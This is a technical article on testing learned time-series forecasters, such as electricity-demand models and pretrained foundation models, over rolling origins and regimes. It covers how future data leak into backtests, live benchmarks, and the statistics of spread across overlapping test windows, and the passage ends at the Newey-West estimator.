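# Testing learned time-series forecasters over moving windows and across regimes

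## Learned forecasters, test windows and regimes

A time-series forecaster is a model that predicts future values of a quantity, such as electricity demand or road traffic, from its past values. A learned forecaster is one whose parameters are fitted to data. Companies and public bodies use such models to schedule power stations and order stock, and usually judge them by their average error on data not used to fit them. An average can hide a short spell in which the model failed badly. A tester can look for such spells by scoring the model over many stretches of time, often overlapping, and seeing how much the scores vary.

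Electricity forecasts lead directly to decisions. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment, so operators schedule generation a day ahead using a forecast of demand, which the industry calls load. In a 2020 article for the International Association for Energy Economics, the economist Dylan Brewer described what forecast errors cost at PJM, which runs a wholesale electricity market in parts of the US Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. When the forecast is too low, the operator has to buy extra generation late and at a higher price. When it is too high, the operator buys too much, which pushes up the day-ahead price.

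EDF, the main French electricity provider, forecasts load with a generalized additive model: a sum of fitted curves for temperature, time of year and the like, plus terms for the load one day and one week earlier. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, fitted such a model to data from January 2012 to August 2019, left its parameters alone, and scored it on the nine months that followed. From September to mid-March its error averaged 1.39% of load. In the first month of the lockdown the figure was 4.83%, and from then until early June it was 3.12%. Weighting the three periods by their days gives an average of about 2.1%, which describes none of them. (All these figures flatter the model a little, since the test used observed temperatures where a working forecaster would have only a weather forecast.)

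The model kept predicting too much demand even though it received the previous day's load as an input every day. When Obst and colleagues let the parameters adjust to lockdown data, the changes included lower weights on the previous day's load for working days, with the largest drop on Monday, and a higher weight for Saturday. The model had learned from years of ordinary weeks how much demand rises from Sunday to Monday and falls from Friday to Saturday, but under lockdown every day looked rather like a Saturday.

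Grid operators in the United States had similar problems. PJM's forecast, which draws on three neural networks among other methods, had an average error of about 3% in March and early April 2020, matching its worst results of the previous five years. CAISO (2020), the operator of California's grid, reported that its load models could not have predicted the stay-at-home order.

### One year on a line

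Suppose that in a made-up year, demand follows its usual pattern in every month except April, when offices close. Forecaster A is accurate in ordinary months but poor in April. Forecaster B is cruder, but its accuracy is the same in all conditions.

```
            Jan  Feb  Mar  Apr  May  Jun  Jul  Aug  Sep  Oct  Nov  Dec
A, error %  1.4  1.4  1.4  4.8  1.4  1.4  1.4  1.4  1.4  1.4  1.4  1.4
B, error %  2.0  2.0  2.0  2.0  2.0  2.0  2.0  2.0  2.0  2.0  2.0  2.0
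window 1    [-----------]
window 2         [-----------]
window 3              [-----------]
  ...
window 10                                                [-----------]
```

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) defines the forecast origin as the last known data point from which the forecasting begins. For a forecast issued at midnight on 31 March, the origin is that moment. The horizon is how far ahead of the origin the forecast reaches, so it is one day for 1 April and a week for 7 April. The context window is the stretch of past values given to the model as input, such as the sixty days up to 31 March. It differs from the training data, which may go back many years and is used to set the model's parameters.

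A test window is a stretch of time over which the tester averages the forecast errors into one result. In the diagram, each window is three months long, so with a new forecast every day it averages about ninety days of errors. The stride is the time from the start of one window to the start of the next, here one month. Because the stride is shorter than the window, neighbouring windows overlap, and the year yields ten results instead of the four from non-overlapping quarters.

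Each error has to become a number before anyone can average it, and the rule for doing so is the loss. Write $y$ for the actual value and $\hat{y}$ for the forecast. Absolute loss, $|y-\hat{y}|$, treats every megawatt of error alike. Squared loss, $(y-\hat{y})^2$, counts an error twice as large four times as heavily. Percentages, as in the French figures, divide the absolute error by the actual value. Scaled losses divide by the typical error of some very simple forecast, so that results for a small town and a large country become comparable. One common version, which Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, applied to retail sales, is the root mean squared scaled error:

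$$\text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{M/S},\qquad M=\frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h}\left(y_{n+k}-\hat{y}_{n+k}\right)^2,\qquad S=\frac{1}{n-s}\sum_{j=1}^{n-s}\left(y_{j+s}-y_j\right)^2$$

Here $M$ is the model's mean squared error over the $h$ steps after the training data end, and $S$ is the mean squared error, within the $n$ training observations, of a simple forecast that repeats the value from $s$ steps earlier (seven, for daily data with a weekly rhythm). Because $S$ is measured on the training period, which may have been easier to forecast, a value above 1 in a difficult month does not mean that the simple forecast would have done better that month.

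The choice of loss can change how a month ranks. Brewer found that March 2020 was PJM's fourth-worst month out of 76 by percentage error, but only 23rd by total absolute error. Demand is low in March, so a large percentage error amounts to fewer megawatt-hours than it would in a busier month. He used total absolute error as a rough guide to economic cost.

A regime is a period, or a recurring condition, in which the process behaves in a roughly constant way that differs from other periods. April in the made-up year is one, and public holidays would be a recurring example. PJM's own forecasters had found that different algorithms work better on holidays and in extreme weather. Econometricians call a sudden change in a series a structural break. The dates of a regime are rarely given. Obst and colleagues started their lockdown period on 16 March 2020, a day before the official order took effect,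 because behaviour had already changed.

### One split or many origins

In the simplest test, called fixed-origin evaluation, the model's builder cuts the history once, fits the model to the data before the cut and scores it on the data after. If the test window is October to December of the made-up year, A wins with an average error of 1.4% against B's 2.0%. If the window is April to June, B wins, because A's average error for those months is 2.5%. Both calculations are correct, but each covers only one quarter, so whoever chooses the quarter also decides the winner, probably without meaning to.

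A poor model may beat a more appropriate one on a single split merely because the series contains outliers or a shift in level, according to the documentation of a forecasting package hosted by the R Project. A single split also produces few errors. With one series and one origin, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, the tester gets only one forecast at each horizon. Extending the horizon gives more errors, but averaging them mixes two different tasks, because a forecast 400 steps ahead depends on trend and season, whereas a forecast one step ahead may depend mostly on what has just happened.

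Rolling-origin evaluation moves the forecast origin forward through the data and forecasts again from each new position. An example in the R documentation uses a series of 25 observations and forecasts one to three steps ahead. A single split at observation 22 gives three errors, one per horizon. Starting at observation 15 and advancing one step at a time gives eight origins and 24 errors, eight at each horizon. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) states that rolling the origin exposes a model to seasonal patterns, trends and anomalies that a single evaluation window may miss.

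For the made-up year, the moving three-month window gives A seven results of 1.4% and three of 2.5%. The three worse results all come from one bad month, which the overlapping windows count three times. A beats B in seven of the ten windows and has the better average for the year, about 1.7% against 2.0%. But B was much better in April, and an operator whose costs are concentrated in unusual months might prefer it.

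Forecasters used rolling-origin tests before machine learning researchers took an interest in them. Hewamalage and colleagues credit Armstrong and Grohman (1972) with one of the first full descriptions. The standard review is Tashman's *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000). He complained that researchers had paid attention to the choice of series and error measure but had never formally analysed how to run the tests, which made studies hard to replicate. For individual series, he recommended rolling origins, re-estimated coefficients and several test periods. He also found that few forecasting programs of the time supported such tests adequately.

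Traders separately developed a similar method. Robert Pardo presented it as walk-forward analysis in his 1992 book *Design, Testing and Optimization of Trading Systems*. The trader tunes a rule on one stretch of prices, for example by choosing the moving-average length that works best over three months, and tests it on the following month. The trader then shifts both periods forward by a month and repeats the process. The rule's record combines the results from all the test months, which in this form are consecutive and do not overlap. Machine-learning researchers also call rolling-origin testing time-series cross-validation or prequential evaluation, among other names.

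### Frozen models and refitted ones

Pardo's procedure and the French test both move forward through time, but they differ in whether the model is refitted. Pardo's trader retunes the rule at every step, which Tashman calls recalibrating. EDF's researchers fitted the standard model once and then only gave it new inputs, which Tashman calls updating.

A test with frozen parameters measures how one model performs as conditions change. When the model is refitted during the test, the results measure a whole procedure, including the refitting schedule and the choice of training data, and a poor window may come from changed conditions or from an unlucky refit. Both tests are reasonable, but good results from monthly refitting are no evidence for a model that will stay frozen for a year.

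How far the two diverge depends on what happens during the test. Zanotti tested combinations of retail sales models over a full year, under schedules that ranged from frequent retraining to none. Without retraining, the combinations that lost accuracy lost less than 2% on Walmart's sales data and less than 3% on a second retail dataset, though uncertainty estimates on the Walmart data suffered more clearly. He attributed the small losses to the absence of substantial structural change in the data. The French lockdown did bring such a change. For that period, Obst and colleagues also tried a Kalman filter, which revises its estimates after each new observation, to keep rescaling the model's fitted curves. It cut the first month's error from 4.83% to 3.66%, and a version that included an abrupt change at the start of the lockdown cut it to 2.73%. Much of the improvement therefore came from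 a person specifying when the regime changed. That was easy in March 2020 because the date was widely reported, but it would be harder with a less obvious break.

Refitting can also come too late. If the builder of forecaster A refits it on 30 April, a month of empty offices enters the training data just as the offices fill up again, and the May forecasts might be worse than the frozen version's. Only a test that refits the forecaster at each origin, using no later data, would show this.

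### Pretrained forecasters

The computing time needed to refit at every origin used to limit how many windows researchers could test with a large model. Time-series foundation models avoid this refitting. Their developers pretrain them on a great many series, and others then apply them to new series without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Well-known families are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) puts Moirai's training data at 27 billion observations.

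*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), the most recent Chronos paper, describes a model with 120 million parameters that accepts a context window of up to 8,192 time steps, a little over eleven months of hourly data. The model forecasts up to 1,024 steps at once, as a set of quantiles (values that the outcome should fall below with a given probability). It isn't fitted to the new series, so any information it uses about that series has to come from the context window. On a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Chronos-2 had the best average accuracy of all the models compared, but an average over tasks doesn't show whether accuracy holds up from one month to the next within a task.

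Such testing now takes little computing time. Ansari and colleagues report that Chronos-2 forecasts 100 series in 0.8 seconds on a mid-range graphics processor. At that rate, a year of daily origins for one series, or 365 inputs, would take about three seconds. The 30,490 product series in the Walmart data would take about four minutes per origin, and so about a day for a year of daily origins. The tester has to keep the inputs for different origins in separate groups, because Chronos-2 shares information among the series in a group and a forecast made in January could otherwise use data from the following December.

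Freezing the model is faster than refitting it and also keeps the parameters identical in every window. Any difference in error between two windows must therefore come from the data, either because the later stretch was harder to forecast or because the context window no longer resembled what followed it. However, the pretraining data may already include the months on which the tester scores the model.

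A tester can now get hundreds of results for one model in a morning. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, and scores would vary somewhat even if conditions never changed, so what does the spread among the results measure? Can it show that a model fails in a particular regime, as A does in April, or does that take a different kind of test? Should a wide spread keep a model out of use even if its average is the best available? How should a tester handle events so rare that no window in the history contains one?

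## How the windows are built and how the future leaks in

To find out whether forecaster A fails in April, a tester needs a record of every forecast with its date and error. The following procedure produces one.

```
choose context C, horizon H, origin step d, refit schedule, first origin
for each origin t, moving by d until fewer than H outcomes remain:
    K = everything published by time t
    if the schedule calls for a refit at t: fit the model on K alone
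    for each series i:
        forecast t+1 ... t+H from the last C values of i in K
        for each horizon h = 1 ... H:
            store i, t, h, forecast, actual value at t+h, loss
choose window length W and stride s
average the stored losses over each window of length W, moving by s
```

The origins move by the step $d$, and the test windows move by the stride $s$. In the made-up year, $d$ was one day and $s$ was one month. Machine-learning benchmarks often treat each forecast as its own test window, so $W$ equals $H$ and there is only one distance to choose.

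Suppose the loop runs for two towns with a horizon of two days, and offices in the northern town close on 1 April. Part of the stored table might look like this:

| Series | Origin | Horizon (days) | Target | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 30 Mar | 1 | 31 Mar | 508 | 500 | 1.6% |
| North | 30 Mar | 2 | 1 Apr | 506 | 480 | 5.4% |
| North | 31 Mar | 1 | 1 Apr | 503 | 480 | 4.8% |
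| North | 31 Mar | 2 | 2 Apr | 504 | 480 | 5.0% |
| South | 30 Mar | 1 | 31 Mar | 203 | 200 | 1.5% |
| South | 30 Mar | 2 | 1 Apr | 204 | 200 | 2.0% |
| South | 31 Mar | 1 | 1 Apr | 197 | 200 | 1.5% |
| South | 31 Mar | 2 | 2 Apr | 203 | 200 | 1.5% |

You can't tell from the average of the eight losses, 2.9%, that only the north had a problem. A tester who keeps the rows can average them by town, month or horizon without running the model again. The tester also has to decide whether to assign each row to a window by its origin or its target date. The forecast made on 30 March for 1 April counts towards March by origin and April by target. The target date is usually the better choice when looking for regimes, because a closed office changes the outcome.

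Benchmark software doesn't always keep these rows. The loop in TFB's *Source code for ts_benchmark.evaluation.strategy.rolling_forecast*, part of a public benchmark for forecasting models, fits a model once, moves the origin through the test period and scores each forecast. It then averages the scores and by default discards the individual results because, according to a comment in the code, they are often too large to save. The concern is reasonable, since a year of daily origins for the 30,490 Walmart series, with a four-week horizon, makes about 312 million rows. But the average alone can't show whether a model did badly in a particular month.

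### Choices in the loop

When a forecaster's context is too short, the resulting errors can be mistaken for a failure to cope with changed conditions. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?*, trained six forecasters with contexts of different lengths. On ETTm1, a standard dataset of quarter-hourly readings with a strong daily cycle, cutting the context from 96 steps (a day) to 12 (three hours) raised the mean squared error of day-ahead forecasts from 0.332 to 0.834. On ETTm2, where the daily cycle is weak, the error rose only from 0.181 to 0.228. A short context also hurt the pretrained model Chronos-Bolt. On hourly electricity data, its error was about 41% higher than that of the trained models with 12 steps of context, but matched theirs with 96.

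If the tester refits the model as the origin moves, test data from one origin can join the training data at the next, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out. The tester can let the training history expand or keep its length fixed by dropping the oldest data. After eight years of daily records, a month of new conditions makes up about 1% of an expanding history but 8% of a fixed one-year history. A refitted model therefore adapts faster with the fixed history, but it has less data to learn from. An expanding history also gives later windows a better-trained model than earlier ones, so errors may fall over time for that reason alone.

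Sometimes the choice of history hardly matters. *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) reports a small experiment that trained a simple model on four different tenths of a weather dataset's training period. The model's average test error stayed between 0.221 and 0.223. Weather of this sort repeats itself, but a model of French electricity demand trained on data from before March 2020 would have forecast that April poorly.

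The step between origins can accidentally line up with the calendar. If the origin starts on a Sunday night and moves seven days at a time, every one-day-ahead forecast is for a Monday, and the tester can't separate the difficulty of Mondays from the difficulty of forecasting one day ahead. A one-day step avoids this for daily data, but with hourly data it causes the same problem, because each horizon always falls on the same hour of the day.

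An early first origin gives more windows and perhaps more regimes, but it leaves the model less history to learn from. Results in the first windows may be poor only because the model was trained on less than a full year of data. To summarize results across several series, the tester must choose between a mean, which can reflect a few very large losses, and a median, which may barely change even if 40 of 400 series fail badly. When one model learns from all the series, the tester has to cut every series at the same date. Otherwise, data from April in one town can help the model forecast the same April in another.

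Regularly spaced windows can miss the end of the data. In a test period of 100 steps with a horizon and stride of 24, the origins fall at 0, 24, 48 and 72, leaving the last four steps unscored. TFB adds an origin at 76, which covers the end but scores 20 steps twice. Its code also allows a cap on the number of windows, which keeps the earliest windows and drops the latest.

A similar loss, which went unnoticed for years, comes from the way deep-learning code feeds test windows to a model in batches. A setting called drop-last discards the final batch if it is incomplete, and the code for the forecasting model Informer, which many later projects inherited, left this setting on for testing. With 100 test windows, a batch size of 32 leaves 96 in the score, and a batch size of 64 leaves only 64. If the windows are in date order, the missing ones are the most recent. TFB (2024) documented that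 this changes reported scores, and *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) turned the setting off for the same reason.

Practice has since improved, but not everywhere. The code audit in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026) found that by September 2026 the Time-Series-Library, a shared collection of models, kept every window. Five of the audited repositories still dropped the last batch by default, not counting one older than the bug report. One of the five is xPatch, whose developers deliberately keep the setting on to match published results and direct readers to separate results without it. The effect is largest on small datasets, so comparisons on them should use only tables from corrected code.

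### Ways for the future to get in

Most leaks violate the loop's definition of $K$ as the data published by time $t$. The easiest to overlook comes from labels, the values that a model learns to predict. Suppose a model predicts total demand over the next three days, and testing starts at an origin on day 11. The training example for day 10 has a label made from days 11, 12 and 13, so it includes demand that the model is about to forecast. The label for day 9 does too, because it runs to day 12. The last safe example is day 8, whose label ends on day 11.

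Marcos López de Prado, a researcher in quantitative finance, developed a method in 2017 for removing such examples, which he called purging. He designed it for cross-validation, where the model may train on data from both before and after the test period. In that setting a second precaution, the embargo, leaves a further gap after the test. For test origins on days 11 to 14, whose labels cover days 12 to 17, the division looks like this:

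```
day    1 ... 8 |  9  10 | 11  12  13  14 | 15  16  17 | 18   19 | 20 ...
use     train  |  purge |      test      |   purge    | embargo | train
```

Days 15 to 17 are removed because they fall within the period that the test labels cover. The two embargoed days are removed because demand just after the test may still depend on what happened during it. The length of an embargo is a judgement, and traders often set it as a small percentage of the data, such as 50 observations out of 1,000.

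A rolling-origin test needs only the purge before the origin, because it never trains on later data. López de Prado objects that such tests follow a single historical path. His alternative cuts the history into, say, six blocks and tests on every possible pair while training on the other four, purging and embargoing each time. The test results from the 15 combinations are then joined into five complete histories. Purging doesn't make this method suitable for regime testing, because a model tested on April 2020 may still have been trained on data from May and June of that year, and its result would then describe a model already trained on data from the lockdown.

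Revised data break the same line of the loop. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of a country's output and correct it later, sometimes more than once. Econometricians call each published version a vintage. A test that loads today's figures gives the model numbers that nobody had at the origin. Grid data are also revised after publication. *TS-Arena* (2026) describes a platform for testing forecasters on live energy data. The platform's database keeps superseded readings along with the corrected ones, so a researcher can rebuild what was available at any past moment. The tester should also decide beforehand which vintage counts as the outcome. The French lockdown test had a similar leak because it used observed temperatures.

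Normalisation can also leak the future, though less visibly. Neural forecasters usually work on standardised values, calculated by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose that demand varies around 100, with a standard deviation of 10, until a break moves it to around 200 for an equally long period. By the first period's statistics, the new level is ten standard deviations above the mean. If the tester computes the mean and standard deviation from the whole series, the old level becomes about −1 and the new one about +1. The break is then only about two standard deviations, which makes the test easier than real use. TFB avoids this by computing its scaling from data before the test period.

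In all these cases the leak flatters the model. It can also flatter the baseline. A common baseline for a series with period $L$ repeats the value from one period earlier, which a programmer may write as

$$\hat{y}_{t+h}=y_{t+h-L}.$$

This is correct up to $h=L$. Beyond that, $t+h-L$ is later than the origin $t$, so the baseline copies actual values from the period it is supposed to forecast. Cakiroglu and colleagues made this mistake themselves and documented it. With hourly data, a daily period of 24 and a horizon of 336, 93% of the baseline's outputs were copies of future outcomes. On the dataset ETTh2 the faulty baseline had an error 15% below that of the trained models, and the corrected one had an error 6% above it. They noticed when their software, allowed to choose the period on validation data, kept choosing two steps for every smooth series. The correct version repeats the last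 full period before the origin:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h}=y_{t-L+1+((h-1)\bmod L)}.$$

A test harness can prevent this error by giving every method, however simple, only the data up to the origin. Other leaks happen outside the loop, for example when someone tunes a model on its own test windows or labels the regimes with hindsight.

### Test data inside pretrained models

With a time-series foundation model, the tester usually has no control over the training data and may not know exactly what they include. If they include the test months, every window in the loop is compromised, even if the tester froze $K$ carefully. *TS-Arena* also describes an indirect leak through related series. For example, a city's bus and metro passenger numbers rise and fall together. If a developer trains a model on the bus numbers and a tester scores it on metro numbers from the same months, the training data already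 contain some information about the test values.

Benchmarks mostly rely on developers to keep test data out of training. GIFT-Eval, which has over 300 million data points, sets aside a fixed test set that developers are supposed to leave out of training, and it includes a flag for possible leakage. Its creators' experiments showed that leakage can inflate scores. But according to *TS-Arena*, the flag doesn't show how much leakage affects a given model's score, because nobody has a version of that model trained without the leaked data for comparison. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) counts fev-bench, another collection of forecasting tasks, among the static benchmarks that share this problem.

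Detecting leakage then depends largely on what each model's developers publish. *TS-ICL* (Le Naour, Nabil and Petralia, 2026) tests a new forecaster from EDF on fev-bench and lists the 31 real datasets mixed with synthetic series to train it. Readers can compare such a list with the benchmark's to find shared datasets, though correlated ones are harder to spot this way.

A tester can sometimes look for contamination by splitting the test windows at the date when a model's training data end. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, which introduced a benchmark called TimesX. They compared two general language models with two time-series foundation models on 120 weekly series of Google search interest. The language models' stated knowledge cutoff was June 2024. According to the developers' descriptions of their training data, the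 time-series models had not seen these series from either before or after that date, so their errors show whether the later months were simply harder to forecast. The errors below are scaled, and lower is better.

| Model | Type | Before June 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | language model | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | language model | 0.606 | 0.681 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | forecaster | 0.563 | 0.573 |
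| Moirai 2.0 | forecaster | 0.691 | 0.696 |

The language models' errors rose by roughly 12 to 15%, while the forecasters' rose by less than 2%. Gemini beat TimesFM before the cutoff but lost to it afterwards, so a tester who used only the earlier windows would have picked the wrong model.

The language models may have memorised the search figures, or they may have known about the elections and product launches behind them. The distinction matters little for a backtest, because a real forecaster would have had neither kind of information. But the experiment covered only two models and one kind of data, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect, and it doesn't measure contamination in forecasters that did train on their test series.

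### Registering forecasts before the outcome

Live testing removes the problem by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. The *TS-Arena* platform runs these tests in rounds. One schedule opens a round each morning at 08:00 UTC, when the platform publishes the latest 1,000 quarter-hourly values of ten German electricity consumption series. Participants have until 08:14, before the next value arrives, to submit forecasts for the next day. The platform rejects late submissions and computes the errors once the day is over. The initial set-up had 14 such schedules, covering 186 energy series from Germany, Finland and the United States.

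Models join at different times, so the platform compares two models only in rounds where both took part. It converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess. It also reports each model's average error, but these averages cover different parts of the year for different models. Chronos-2 had the highest rating, 1289, and a scaled error of 0.732. TiRex, another pretrained forecaster, had the second-highest rating, 1270, but a lower error of 0.682. *TS-Arena* attributes such differences to larger models doing very well on some series and worse on others. The difference in the periods covered could also be responsible, since Chronos-2 entered only in mid-October and TiRex had been in the test since the end of May.

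These first results came from running the models over 2025 after the fact to fill the leaderboard, with each model entering from its release date. That keeps the test months out of the training data as long as nobody changed the model later, but the forecasts were not registered in advance. Over more than 5,000 rounds, most of the pretrained models beat the best simple baseline, which repeats the last seasonal pattern and had a rating of 922. Two versions of one pretrained model, VisionTS++, did worse.

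The top ratings have overlapping error intervals, and the intervals are themselves questionable. The platform computes them by replaying the same rounds in 500 random orders, so they measure how much the ratings depend on the order of the rounds but not how much the ratings would change with data from a different year. The intervals are also supposed to narrow as a model completes more rounds, but they hardly do. Chronos-2's interval was 183 points wide after 1,488 rounds, and the older Chronos-Bolt base model's was 182 points wide after 5,090.

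*Impermanent*, a live benchmark by Garza and colleagues, uses a less regular source of data. It tests forecasts of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for 400 popular projects. The series are hourly, daily, weekly and monthly counts of new issues, proposed changes, code uploads and stars. Forecast origins are exactly one horizon apart, so no outcome counts twice at the same frequency. The scoring leaves out the latest origin because its data may be incomplete.

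In the first results, up to 12 February 2026, four pretrained models took the top four places among eleven. TimesFM had the lowest median error, 0.609 on a scale where always predicting zero scores about 1. Repeating the last season gave better point forecasts than every conventional statistical model in the test, but its uncertainty estimates were poor. The published schedule allows for only about five origins at each frequency by that date, and the hourly part covers less than a week. Some of the forecasts can't have been made live, because the first monthly origin is 1 October 2025 and Chronos-2 came out on 17 October.

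A live record grows only as time passes. After a year it contains one winter and one of each public holiday, and it may contain no structural break. *TS-Arena* warns that a newcomer's high rating may reflect the market conditions of its first months. Developers also replace their models quickly. Google released TimesFM 2.0 in December 2024 and version 2.5 nine months later. Version 2.0 could not have completed a year of live forecasts by then, and the record for version 2.5 had to start from zero.

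The choice of series can narrow the range of conditions further. *TS-Arena* leaves out generation from coal and gas, which stays at zero for long periods and then jumps when demand is high and there is little wind or sun. This exclusion is reasonable because the models received no weather data and could hardly have predicted the jumps, but the jumps come in hours when a grid operator would most want a good forecast.

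To score a new model on March 2020, a tester still has to use historical windows and accept the risk that the model trained on them. Live windows avoid that risk only for models that existed when those windows were live. The platform publishes an archive of its contexts, forecasts and outcomes every quarter, and developers can train their next models on it.

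## What the spread across overlapping windows shows

Suppose a tester has stored one loss a day for 1,000 days. The losses have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, which is about the ratio for absolute errors when the errors are normally distributed. The tester averages the losses over 50-day windows that start 5 days apart. The first window covers days 1 to 50, the next days 6 to 55 and the last days 951 to 1,000, which makes (1,000 − 50)/5 + 1 = 191 windows. Some of the averages are well above 1 and others well below it, and the tester wants to know whether they differ because the model fails under certain conditions.

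### Summaries of the window results

The standard deviation of the 191 averages measures how far a typical window lies from the overall mean. It treats unusually good and unusually bad windows alike, and it can depend almost entirely on a few extreme losses. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) compares two methods of forecasting value at risk, the loss that a bank's portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability. One method uses a moving stretch of recent returns, and the other is GARCH, a model in which volatility depends on recent volatility. The differences in loss between the two had an estimated tail index of about 1.5, which means that a difference twice as large is only about 2.8 times rarer. Such a series has a mean but an infinite variance, so its sample standard deviation does not converge as the tester collects more data. Most of the largest differences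 were failures of the moving-stretch method, which the standard deviation cannot show because it ignores the direction of each difference.

A quantile, such as the value that 90% of the windows stay below, does not show how bad the remaining 10% are. Their severity can be measured by averaging the worst tenth of the results, which risk managers call conditional value at risk. With 191 windows, this measure averages only 19 results. A single bad spell of 50 days overlaps 19 windows, so the average may describe one event.

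Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, rejected this average as a way to compare models whose scores have different scales. They instead counted outliers, meaning results more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the first quartile or above the third. Because this threshold depends on each model's spread, a model whose results hardly vary can have many harmless outliers.

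The worst window shows failure most directly, and the tester can look up its dates. But it tends to be worse for a model with a longer test record than for an equally good model with a shorter one. Among 20 independent windows with normally distributed averages, the worst lies about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and among 100 windows about 2.5.

The share of windows in which a model loses to a simple baseline, such as repeating last week's values, is easy to explain to a manager. But it leaves out the size of each win or loss, so a model that wins 95 windows narrowly and loses 5 disastrously looks excellent. Overlapping windows are also not independent. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) uses 400-day windows that move by one day, so consecutive windows share 399 days. It uses the percentage of favourable windows to describe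 how persistently a result held, not to test significance.

None of these summaries depends on the order of the windows. They would be the same whether nineteen bad windows came in a row, perhaps because of one lockdown, or were scattered through the record, perhaps through ordinary bad luck. The tester should therefore keep the dates, which are also needed for formal tests of changing accuracy.

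### Spread without a regime

If the daily losses are independent, the average of 50 of them has a standard deviation of $0.8/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.11. Real forecasters' losses are rarely independent. A heatwave lasts several days, and a model that slightly overestimates demand today will probably do so tomorrow. Forecasts several steps ahead also share outcomes. For example, week-long forecasts issued on Monday and Tuesday have six target days in common.

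Suppose instead that losses on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.6, losses two days apart 0.36, losses three days apart 0.216, and so on. Statisticians call this first-order autocorrelation. For a window of $W$ days and a daily variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the window average is

$$\text{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2}{W}\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{W-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{W}\right)0.6^k\right]=\frac{0.64}{50}\times 3.85\approx 0.049.$$

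Its standard deviation is about 0.22, twice the figure for independent losses. Yet the expected loss is 1 on every one of the 1,000 days, and no regime exists. The other summaries also get worse (the values assume that window averages are roughly normal):

| Summary of the 191 windows | Independent losses | Autocorrelation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 90th percentile | 1.14 | 1.28 |
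| Average of the worst tenth | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| Worst window | about 1.3 | about 1.5 |

A tester can't interpret a standard deviation of 0.24 without knowing what value to expect under stable conditions. It looks like strong evidence of regimes if the expected value is 0.11, but ordinary if that value is 0.22. The standard deviation also varies by chance around the expected value, because 1,000 days contain only 20 separate windows. With an autocorrelation of 0.6, a stable record would usually give a standard deviation between about 0.16 and 0.28.

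If a real regime doubles the expected loss to 2 for 100 consecutive days, the standard deviation of the window results rises to about 0.35, well outside that range. If the regime lasts only 25 days, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and the tester learns nothing from it. A tester who relies on the spread across 50-day windows can therefore detect a long bad spell but miss a short one of the same severity.

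### How overlap multiplies the results

Neighbouring windows in the example share 45 of their 50 days. If daily losses are independent, each shared day adds $\sigma^2/50^2$ to the covariance of the two averages, which makes $45\sigma^2/50^2$ in all. Each average has a variance of $\sigma^2/50$. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of 45/50, or 0.9. For windows of length $W$ that start a stride $s$ apart, the general formula is

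$$\text{Corr}=\frac{W-s}{W}\quad\text{for } s<W,$$

and zero when the windows don't overlap.

Lee (2026), in *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*, derived the same formula for investment returns. Two 36-month averages whose windows start one month apart have a correlation of 0.972, even if past returns don't predict the next month's return. A plot of moving-window errors will therefore show long, smooth rises and falls even when the daily losses are random, and people easily mistake these for regimes.

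A window that includes the outcome can also seem to predict it. Lee simulated 500,000 independent monthly returns and called the worst tenth crashes. A crash was about 1.6 times as likely in months when the 36-month average was negative, but that average included the crash month. For the following month, the ratio was 1.0. Similarly, a forecaster's bad windows will coincide with the bad days inside them, but this doesn't show that a bad window predicts more bad days after it.

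The 191 results also can't be treated as independent when estimating how precisely the test measures the overall mean. If they were independent, the standard error of their mean would be $0.113/\sqrt{191}$, or 0.008. But together they contain only 1,000 losses, and the mean of 1,000 independent losses has a standard error of $0.8/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.025. The first figure is about a third of that. A tester who made this mistake when comparing two equally good models at the usual 5% significance level would find a significant difference about half the time.

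### Long-run variance

Even 0.025 is too small when the losses are autocorrelated. The correct standard error uses the long-run variance, which counts the covariances between losses at different times:

$$\Omega=\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma_k,\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\Omega/n}.$$

Here $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the daily losses, $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between losses $k$ days apart, and $n$ is the number of days. With an autocorrelation of 0.6, $\Omega$ is 0.64 × 4 = 2.56, and the standard error of the mean is 0.051, twice what it would be if the losses were independent. The long-run variance also gives a quick estimate of the spread to expect without regimes. For 50-day windows, the estimate is $\sqrt{2.56/50}$, or about 0.23, and the exact value is 0.22.

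In practice the tester has to estimate the covariances. The econometricians Whitney Newey and Kenneth West published the most widely used estimator in 1987:

$$\hat\Omega=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{k}{K+1}\right)\hat\gamma_k,\qquad \hat\gamma_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n-k}(L_t-\bar L)(L_{t+k}-\bar L).$$

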